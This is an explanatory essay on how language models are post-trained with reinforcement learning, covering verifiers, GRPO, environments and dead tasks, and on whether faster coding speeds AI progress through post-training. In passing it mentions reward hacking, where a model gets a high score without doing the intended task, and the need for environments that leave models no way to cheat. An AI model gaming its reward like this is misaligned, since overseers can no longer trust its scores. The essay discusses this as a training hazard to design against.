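# Post-training engineering as the main route from faster coding to faster AI progress

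## How language models are trained after pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Training changes its weights, the billions of numbers its behavior depends on. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions, reasons through problems and operates software. Much of post-training runs on code that people write for the purpose, so it bears on whether AI that writes code will also make AI improve faster.

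During pretraining, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from web pages and e-books. The result of pretraining is a base model, which has learned a great deal but mostly just continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions in the style of an exam paper. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole training run at the Allen Institute for AI, with about 47 days of pretraining followed by about 9 days of post-training.

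Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, using the same method as in pretraining. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a full recipe of this kind from Amazon, which used nine million examples from 17 public datasets covering chat, mathematics, science, code and tool use. The model received the user messages and tool outputs as context and learned to produce only the assistant's side.

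A drawback of fine-tuning is that a person or another model has to supply a good response to every prompt. Guo and colleagues suspected that human-style solutions might even hold a model back, and they trained one version, R1-Zero, without fine-tuning. It reasoned well, but it mixed languages and its answers were hard to read, so they used some fine-tuning for the main model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a problem and a way to check the answer, but no sample response. The model produces attempts, a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For mathematics the check can be very simple. Guo and colleagues gave a score of 1 if the model's final answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. They left out proofs because they had no reliable way to check them.

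When a program can't check an answer, another model scores it, often one trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. These judging models are easier to fool than programs, so Chang and colleagues ran RL on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked reliably, early in their sequence and left open-ended preferences to the end. This gave the model being trained less time for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended).

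### One training step on one coding task

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an invented example in which a model has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

A task consists of a prompt and a verifier. The verifier is a program, or for some tasks a judging model, that scores an attempt. For example, the prompt might describe a login page that accepts empty passwords and ask for a fix. The verifier then runs tests that try to log in with an empty password and with no password, and the attempt passes only if the page refuses both. A sensible verifier also reruns the project's older tests to catch fixes that lock everyone out.

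An RL environment is the software setting in which the model makes its attempts. It includes the files, the tools, and whatever determines what the tools do. For the log-in bug, it consists of the website's code in its broken state, an operating system, and tools for reading and changing files. Engineers often package all this as a container, a sealed bundle of files and programs that starts up identically on any machine. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training an open coding agent at modest scale, on about 4,500 problems from real software projects, each with its own container image. The model had four tools, for running commands, searching, editing files and submitting its work.

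In the training step, the software starts 64 copies of the container and has the model attempt the task once in each. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. One adds a check for an empty password, another also covers a missing password, and a third edits the wrong file. Each complete attempt, from prompt to submission, is called a rollout. A coding rollout can run to dozens of commands, so it takes a lot of computation. The number of rollouts per task varies widely. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 for each mathematics question in *DeepSeekMath*, Guo and colleagues sampled 16, and Together AI sampled 8 for each coding problem.

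When the rollouts have finished, the verifier runs its tests in each container. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so the attempt that didn't handle the missing password scores the same as the one that edited the wrong file. Together AI used this rule, with a five-minute limit on the tests.

Say 16 of the 64 pass. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. It gives rollout $i$, with score $r_i$, an "advantage":

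$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{64})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{64})}$$

The mean here is 16/64, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 0.43. Each passing rollout therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58.

To update the weights, the algorithm works out, for every token the model wrote, which small change would make that token more likely. It multiplies each change by the rollout's advantage and adds up the results. This makes the model a little more likely to repeat what it did in the 16 passing attempts and a little less likely to repeat what it did in the other 48. GRPO also limits how much the model changes. It caps the gain from changing any one token's probability within an update, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

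This scheme assigns credit crudely, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it was part of the decisive edit or a pointless detour. Together AI found that agents sometimes wrote a correct patch and then kept editing unrelated files, and that rewarding these rollouts could make training collapse. The team excluded from the update any rollout that ran out of time, steps or context.

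In practice, each step covers many tasks. Guo and colleagues used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and Together AI used 64 problems with 8 each, for 512 rollouts in both cases. The next step repeats the process with the updated weights. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. 200 steps raised the coding agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects, from 23% to 42%.

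### Tasks that teach nothing

Suppose instead that all 64 rollouts fix the log-in bug. Every score is 1, so the mean is also 1 and the top of the fraction is zero for every rollout. (The bottom is zero too, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Every advantage is therefore zero, and the scores don't push the weights in any direction. The same happens if all 64 fail. GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so when every attempt gets the same score, the computing time is wasted.

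*DAPO* (2025), a modification of GRPO, reports that these dead tasks also shrink the batch's update and make it noisier, and that the number of always-solved tasks keeps growing during training. DAPO therefore keeps sampling until the batch holds only tasks with mixed results, a method that *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still builds on. Chang and colleagues also drop prompts that the model always solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves.

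The formula above can give misleading advantages even when some rollouts pass and others fail. A lone success among 64 rollouts gets an advantage of about 7.9, while a success on a task that half the rollouts pass gets 1.0. Together AI dropped the division by the standard deviation because it distorts the balance between hard and easy problems. Without that division, the two successes get 0.98 and 0.5.

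Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said that a task should have a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The number of rollouts matters because a model that fixes the log-in bug 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but only a 15% chance in 8. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives a similar reason why GRPO often uses far more attempts per prompt than older methods, which is that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts at the same prompt.

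A task that a model never passes may be too hard for now and become useful after more training, or it may be broken. Anthropic considers a broken task the likelier explanation when a leading model fails every one of many tries. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, it solves more of the tasks on every try, so people have to make harder ones.

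### The software around the loop

To check whether a model has improved in general, developers use an evaluation harness, software that runs the model on a fixed set of tests and records the scores. Scores on training tasks are not enough, because the model has practiced on those tasks. The harness works much like the training loop without the weight update. If the log-in bug were in a test set, the harness would start the container, give the model the prompt, collect several attempts, run the verifier and report how many passed. The term "agent harness" refers instead to the software around a model that lets it call tools.

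A data pipeline is a chain of programs that turns raw material into training data. For a real bug like the log-in one, it might find an old repair in a public code repository, restore the code from before the repair, build the container, and confirm that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. Pipelines can also produce verifiers. Guo and colleagues wanted to use programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, so they had an older model write programs that generate test cases. They used contestants' correct solutions to remove faulty tests, and incorrect solutions to select tests that catch mistakes.

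Developers must also keep benchmark questions out of the training data. Together AI excluded every software project that appears in SWE-bench Verified. Chang and colleagues searched their nine million fine-tuning examples for overlap with the benchmarks they planned to report results on, and removed the 4,187 that overlapped.

People in the field use several of these words loosely. Barber and Denain note that "environment" can mean a single container with one task or a collection of containers with many. In older RL theory, the environment also includes the scoring rule, and a task is only a starting situation. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, call the task, environment and verifier together a "gym". Anthropic calls the verifier a "grader" and one attempt a "trial". This makes counts hard to compare. One imitation of a spreadsheet program may serve hundreds of tasks, while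 a coding environment often holds just one, so "a thousand environments" could describe very different amounts of work.

### From exam problems to office work

This kind of training became central with two models, o1 and R1-Zero. OpenAI's o1, presented in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), kept improving with more RL and solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, where the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Four months later, Guo and colleagues published a training method that others could copy, which raised R1-Zero's score on the same exam from 15.6% to 77.9%.

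DeepSeek had made little use of RL for software engineering because running the tests took too long, but by July 2025 Together AI was training on thousands of real bugs. The people Barber and Denain interviewed expected strong growth in training on office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and on longer tasks that cross several applications.

Research from 2026 fits that expectation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates office tasks ending in a finished spreadsheet, document or slide deck, and the training in *Cowork-Gym* (2026) combines fine-tuning with RL on software-generated work environments. Noronha and colleagues give an example in which a purchasing manager asks whether the company's Asian suppliers are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The model has to pick out 96 relevant deliveries from 800 records and find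 the right standard among similar-looking ones. The verifier checks that the model reports an on-time rate within one percentage point of 81.25%, identifies the standard as 90%, and concludes that the suppliers fall short. Code repositories often come with tests, but for the purchasing question the pipeline had to make up the company, the records, the decoys and the answer key.

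## The argument in five premises

Labs have to make most RL tasks, like the purchasing question, from scratch, and that takes software. Hence the argument that faster coding speeds up AI progress more through post-training than through pretraining research. It has five premises:

1. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from post-training.
2. Most of the human work in post-training is software work: building environments, verifiers, evaluation harnesses and data pipelines.
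3. The supply of good environments and tasks sets the pace of post-training, more than computing power (compute) does.
4. Coding agents do this software work much faster than people did without them.
5. Once the software gets built faster, no other step holds progress back.

If all five premises are true, a lab whose engineers become much faster at coding should see its models improve much faster too. Faster coding would speed up pretraining research less, because testing an idea there requires a training run, which takes the same chips and the same number of weeks however quickly someone wrote the code.

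### Who has argued what

The argument is a composite, and several of the people who supplied parts of it reject other parts.

Mechanize has pushed premise 3 the hardest. It builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI labs, so it earns money when labs believe that environments are scarce. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), published on the company's site, argues that AI has outgrown its old kind of training data. Contractors used to label text and images in bulk, often for a few dollars an hour, and that was enough to make a friendly chatbot. Today's models struggle with long, complicated jobs. To teach a model to be an infrastructure engineer, for example, an environment has to go beyond a few simple tests and check whether the systems the model builds survive a failed part, resist attackers and cope with growth.

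The historical evidence is a comparison between two models. AlphaGo Zero, Google's Go-playing program, used more training compute than OpenAI's GPT-3 but could only play Go, because it was trained only on Go. GPT-3 learned from human language and could write essays and code. The comparison is good evidence that training data determines what a model can do, but weaker evidence that data is scarcer than compute, because GPT-3's text was already available on the internet to anyone willing to use the compute needed to train on it.

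Besiroglu and colleagues also say the bottleneck is experts' tacit knowledge (know-how that people have but haven't written down), and they want full-time specialists to spend months putting it into environments. If they are right, that is a reason to believe premise 3 but also a reason to doubt premise 2, since the slow part may be getting engineers to put their judgment into words. In a follow-up, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that labs would turn away from cheap automated task generation and toward a more labor-intensive process, which fits badly with premise 4.

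Premises 1 and 2 draw heavily on work by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute 18 months of gains at OpenAI to post-training and call making RL tasks "quite labor intensive". They also credit a large increase in RL compute, so their evidence for premise 1 is also some evidence against premise 3. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) say that RL takes much larger engineering teams than pretraining. But they reject premise 5, because they think AI will clear the engineering bottlenecks while other things, including access to compute, also hold back model development.

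Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck. They also cite Kevin Lu, an AI researcher, for the view that scaling environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress. That is a weaker claim than premise 3, and it doesn't involve coding agents.

The link to self-improving AI comes mostly from comment threads. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that better RL environments are already part of the existing trend and so probably won't push progress above it. He did expect substantial gains from AI help with building environments. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called this a plausible channel for recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the making of better AI) and asked why Greenblatt didn't give it more weight in his estimate. A commenter on a forum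 copy of the post put data and environments at about a third of AI research and development. Neither commenter gave a worked-out argument, and the one-third figure is a guess.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

When people say that labor is the bottleneck in post-training, they may mean that labor is a large share of the cost, that it is the binding constraint, or that faster coding would greatly speed up progress. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

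The claim about cost can be checked against labs' accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that labs report compute spending as a percentage of all their spending on AI research and development, which would be easy because they already track these budgets. Labor's share is probably small. Barber and Denain note that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research compute was projected to cost around $19 billion in 2026. Even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size, compute would cost far more than environments.

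Such figures don't show that labor hardly matters, because *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also predicts that compute's share of spending will rise as AI takes over work from people. A lab that spends nearly everything on compute might have been short of chips all along, or it might have automated its environment building very successfully.

Post-training is labor-limited if a given percentage increase in labor would raise output much more than the same percentage increase in compute, and compute-limited if the reverse is true. An input can be the binding constraint even if it accounts for a tiny share of the lab's spending.

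The last claim is about the coding speedup, meaning how many times faster a given piece of software work gets done with AI. Economists would measure its effect on progress as an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of progress with respect to coding speed can be low even where labor limits progress, because coding is only part of the labor.

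Suppose a team needs ten days to produce an environment, four for writing code and six for choosing tasks, consulting experts and checking the verifier. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the four days shrink to 0.4 and the total to 6.4, so the team produces about 56% more environments. Infinitely fast coding would give 67% more. The elasticity also falls as coding speeds up. At first, coding takes 40% of the time, and a 1% increase in coding speed yields about 0.4% more environments. After the tenfold speedup, coding takes about 6% of the time, and another 1% yields only about 0.06% more. These figures measure environment output, not how much the extra environments improve the model.

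### A lab short of good tasks, and a lab with a backlog

Erdil and colleagues estimated that a training task would soon use about $2,400 of compute over its lifetime, counting reuse in several training runs. At that rate, a lab that spent $100 on building each of 10,000 tasks would spend $1 million on labor and $24 million on compute, so labor would be 4% of the total.

Now suppose that 7,000 of the tasks are dead, meaning that every rollout passes or every rollout fails, which wastes $16.8 million of compute. Doubling the chips would mostly double the waste, although extra rollouts would make a few tasks that the model solves very rarely useful for training. Replacing the 7,000 dead tasks with good ones would more than triple the useful training on the same chips. Labor is a trivial share of this lab's costs, but it is clearly the binding constraint.

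The lab could respond by buying better tasks. Even at $2,000 each, near the top of the usual price range, 7,000 replacements would cost $14 million, less than the compute they would save. Erdil and colleagues predict, for much the same reason, that labs will spend more per task as compute per task grows. If they are right and good tasks are for sale, the shortage will end on its own. It will last only where labs can't quickly buy quality, and there is some evidence that this happens. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard.

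Whether faster coding helps this lab depends on why its good tasks are scarce. Coding agents help right away if the lab is waiting for engineers to finish a working imitation of accounting software. But if it lacks people who can tell a good task from a bad one, the agents may just produce more bad tasks.

Suppose a second lab has a year's stock of good tasks that it hasn't used yet. It may have paid many engineers and experts to build them, and labor could easily be half of its post-training spending so far. But doubling that staff now would only add to the unused stock. Chips limit this lab's progress, so agents that build environments ten times faster would not improve this year's models.

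That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, tasks become less useful as models improve, so a year's stock for today's model might last the next one only a few months. The software around the tasks stays useful longer, and Kourabi and Patel report that labs reuse imitation websites for later models. Second, faster coding can also help a compute-limited lab get more out of its hardware. Patel and Kourabi say a huge amount of lab engineering does this, for instance through better compilers and memory management. But this work isn't environment labor, so it doesn't support premise 3.

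A real lab can be in both positions at once. It might have more competition math problems than it can use and hardly any good tasks about insurance claims. So post-training may be labor-limited for some kinds of task but not others, and a lab would gain most from faster coding in the areas it has only just started on.

### What would refute each premise

**Premise 1, that post-training drives progress,** would fail if most of the gains came from new base models. A clean test would apply the same post-training to an old and a new base model, then apply old and new post-training to the same base model. OpenAI's record comes close to the second half of that test, since o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, according to Kourabi and Patel. They add that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got significant gains from scaling up pretraining, so OpenAI may be an unusual case.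 In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) say that RL "elicits" agentic coding ability from pretrained models, which suggests that the base model matters even when the gains are credited to RL. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) claims more broadly that better data, including pretraining data, accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

**Premise 2 (the work is software work).** Patel and Kourabi list many engineering requirements for environments, which must respond quickly, recover from crashes, run many rollouts at once and leave the model no way to cheat. But Kourabi and Patel say that software engineers build the environment while contracted doctors, lawyers and finance professionals often design the tasks, write the expected solutions and sometimes grade the attempts. The premise would be false if these contractors worked most of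 the hours, which time records could show.

**Premise 3 (good environments set the pace).** An experiment would refute this premise if it showed that extra compute on a fixed set of tasks improved a model about as much as extra compute and extra tasks together. A large backlog of good, unused tasks at the leading labs would also refute it. In support of the premise, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that benchmarks for agents contain a few dozen to a few hundred handmade tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

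Some direct evidence suggests that variety matters. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One was trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and the other on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. Despite training on fewer problems, the second model solved more of a coding benchmark when allowed ten tries per question. It also did better on mathematics, which neither model had trained on. So the mix of environments can matter more than the number of problems. But the result also complicates premise 3, because the more effective problems were synthetic. If programs can produce useful tasks cheaply, the supply may not depend much on human labor.

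**Premise 4 (agents do the work much faster).** The relevant output is environments that pass quality control. One test would be to give agents to half of a group of teams and count the environments each half gets accepted per week. If the counts were about equal, the premise would be false, however much code the agents had written. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI to throw together imitation websites that are too buggy to train on, and a count of finished websites would include these.

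**Premise 5 (nothing else gets in the way).** This premise would be false if labs produced several times as many good environments but their models improved no faster. Compute is the obvious next obstacle, though *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conflicting estimates of how well labor can replace it.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, proposes a different obstacle, the need for real-world feedback. He agrees that building environments is a major source of progress. But he argues that models get good at what they practice, and that for most jobs there is writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it. In his view, automated researchers confined to a data center couldn't create the missing practice, because they couldn't judge success at work they don't yet understand. Some of the information they would need doesn't exist until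 customers use a product. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

Reed argues against the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce superintelligence in every field, a much stronger claim than premise 5. He also makes an exception for coding, where the text a model trains on is the work itself. So the premise could be true of coding but not of law or sales. Reed's view would gain support if a model trained on many more simulated sales calls did better in the simulations but sold no more to real customers.

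## How much recent progress comes from post-training

The best evidence for premise 1 is that, by Kourabi and Patel's account, OpenAI kept the GPT-4o base for 18 months and improved its flagship models through post-training alone. But it did so at least partly because it was having trouble with pretraining, which Kourabi and Patel say it has since fixed.

Figures from OpenAI, which rarely describes how it builds its models, now support that outside account. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

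Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for all $N$ tokens of a text, with $p_i$ as the probability the model gave to the $i$-th correct token, gives the loss:

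$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Researchers also call this log-perplexity. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%. A lower loss means better prediction. Because the test uses the base model, later RL on that model doesn't affect the result.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. His reply compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

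| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss stayed between 0.902 and 0.904. The nearly equal losses show that better pretraining, at least as measured by loss, didn't produce the gain, though they don't prove that the three models in that range share a base. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, predicted text better than the others but scored 12 points below o3.

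In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits RL with "much" of the 22 points. That is safer than crediting it with all of them, because reasoning models also use more compute on each answer. RL taught o3 to make good use of that extra compute, so it would be hard to split the credit further.

The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. According to Faisal, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI found a speedup in three of four measures of industry-wide progress. The best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

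Google fits this pattern less well. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro probably took less than 5% as much compute as pretraining it. Yet on the public version of the index, Epoch AI gives the model 144.6 in March 2025, close to the 147.1 that o3 got a few weeks later. Either most of the model's capability came from pretraining, or a small amount of post-training compute improved it a lot.

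### Better algorithms or better data

Gains in training efficiency offer a broader argument for the premise. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold rate implies something like a millionfold gain between them. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large.

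Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most of the gain to better data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they filter heavily, adjust the mix, and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments. The Epoch AI essay identifies the strongest part of the case as synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute.

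Epoch's essay also gives a rival explanation, in which a few design changes become more valuable as training runs grow. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extrapolating the curve to $10^{23}$ operations, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but the largest experiments stopped at $10^{18}$. The essay concludes that both explanations are probably partly right.

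In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. As measured by ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

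Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, millions of times fewer than a leading model uses. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb mediocre text. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of the newer recipes, since many of the changes were needed for very large training runs to work at all.

This evidence supports premise 1 less than it seems to. "Data" covers both web text for pretraining and environments for RL, and Patel and Han tested only web text. Estimates of efficiency gains don't settle the matter either, because labs publish too little about their post-training compute to work out a trend. The data thesis is good evidence that progress depends on work other than inventing algorithms, but it doesn't show whether that work happens in pretraining or post-training. If much of it happens in pretraining, premise 1 is weaker,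 although faster coding might still help. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could improve pretraining data by training on different mixtures and comparing the results.

People also disagree about what the thesis implies for the future. Millidge found it slightly discouraging, arguing that if labs have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, today's models lack some core ability to learn. A reply to the essay accepted most of the facts but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that labs can keep finding economically valuable skills their models lack, building environments for them, and including those environments in the next training run, until they have covered a large part of the economy. Coding agents already speed up some of this work. The reply depends on premises 4 and 5, since the cycle accelerates only if agents can do its slow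 parts.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

The clean test of premise 1 compares old and new base models, each with old and new post-training. OpenAI's models cover three of these four combinations. The GPT-4o base scored 127 without reasoning training and 149 with it, and the better GPT-4.5 base scored 137 without it. Nobody has published a score for GPT-4.5 with the post-training that o3 received.

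That missing model would score 159 if the gains simply added up, but a better base model probably also gets more out of the same RL. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying knowledge that post-training lets the model use. A better base model might also succeed once in 50 attempts at a task the old one never solved, and so learn from it.

Assuming the missing model would score 165, post-training contributed 22 of the 38 points gained since GPT-4o (58%) if we add it to the old base, and 28 points (74%) if we add it to the new one. Both figures are valid because there is no single correct way to split a total between two gains that multiply each other.

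Labs also reuse data from RL. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI uses data from its post-training projects in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. Labs save rollouts from their RL environments for the same purpose. An environment that engineers built in 2025 can therefore improve the next model before that model's own RL begins, and an outsider might attribute the improvement to the base model. If OpenAI's base-model measurements include any training on this data, part of the recent fall in loss should be credited to post-training.

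Benchmarks can distort the split in the other direction. Labs build RL tasks in areas where programs can check the answers, such as mathematics and code, and benchmark makers prefer those areas for the same reason. A model that has practiced thousands of similar problems may gain more points than it gains in general ability, so the scores can overstate post-training's contribution. The Epoch AI essay treats this as only a slight reason for doubt, since models do apply some of what they learn to new kinds of problems. Millidge's critics made a similar point, noting that Claude got better at Pokémon without training on it.

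### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss record supports the premise for 2025 but weakens it for 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of 41%, a year of progress would raise that to about 42% at the old pace and about 48% at the new one.

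In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same chart model by model. He sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. On the chart, improvement resumes with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2.

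Pachocki draws from his data the stronger conclusion that developers' varied methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text. That could well be true of the abilities a model ends up with, but it doesn't explain the difference between GPT-4o and o3, which got roughly the same amount from pretraining. His view would imply that post-training on a fixed base eventually has no more abilities to draw out. OpenAI hadn't clearly reached that point by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 on the public index that December, 8 points above o3, although some of the difference may come from the extra compute that the Pro version uses on each answer.

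There are also doubts about the chart itself. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has objected that newer models train on more code, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it is. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and loss rises even when the model is just as good. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, in which case the flat stretch from GPT-4 onward could hide real progress in pretraining. The tokenizer change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, since both came after it.

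If the fall in loss is real, it could still be a one-time recovery. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once, and METR's line bends at about the same time. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used computing power that was already available. The loss would fall quickly until the backlog ran out. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

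OpenAI's 18 months on one base model show that post-training can sustain progress by itself. But its pretraining wasn't working for most of that time, so the period doesn't show that post-training beats pretraining when both are working.

It's also unclear how much a lower loss improves capability. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.027 below GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that ratio, a drop in loss of 0.156 a year would add almost 60 points a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's best score on the public index rose by only about 11.5 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, but most of those months came before the bend.

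A later analysis of the index found no such surge. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the two leading labs have each had a single speedup of roughly twofold, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. So when OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast, its capability trend showed no second obvious bend. The index may not capture the gains from better prediction well, or post-training may have started contributing less just as pretraining contributed more. There may also be too few models since February for a bend to show.

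nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it got the jump from large-scale reasoning RL a year after OpenAI did, whereas many people credit coding agents that help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's recent record is evidence for premise 1, but this explanation rests on the shape of two curves, which other causes could also produce.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show pretraining and post-training improving together. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, describes an unreleased model from November with a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clear jump in capability over Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. We can't tell how much of that jump came from each stage without knowing how the post-training also changed. According to the same report, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer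 than $10^{26}$ operations in training, less than outsiders had assumed. Faisal infers from this that better methods have mattered more than larger runs, which would mean that pretraining too now depends heavily on research.

### Progress at a fixed loss

The closest thing to a measurement that separates the two contributions uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of each one's base model. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from two things, the loss of its base and its release date:

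$$\text{score} = a + b \cdot \text{loss} + c \cdot \text{date}$$

The coefficient $c$ is the number of points a year that models gain when the loss stays the same. It is estimated at 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so $c$ is 52% of that total, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers and measured them separately on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference. This somewhat weakens Ord's objection, at least for open models.

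The 52% includes anything that raises scores without lowering loss, such as giving models more time to think, so not all of it comes from post-training. But every model in the sample already reasons, so the calculation leaves out the one-off jump from ordinary to reasoning models, which was probably post-training's largest single contribution. The division also compares a trend across all 19 models with a trend among only the best ones, and the two may rise at different rates. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

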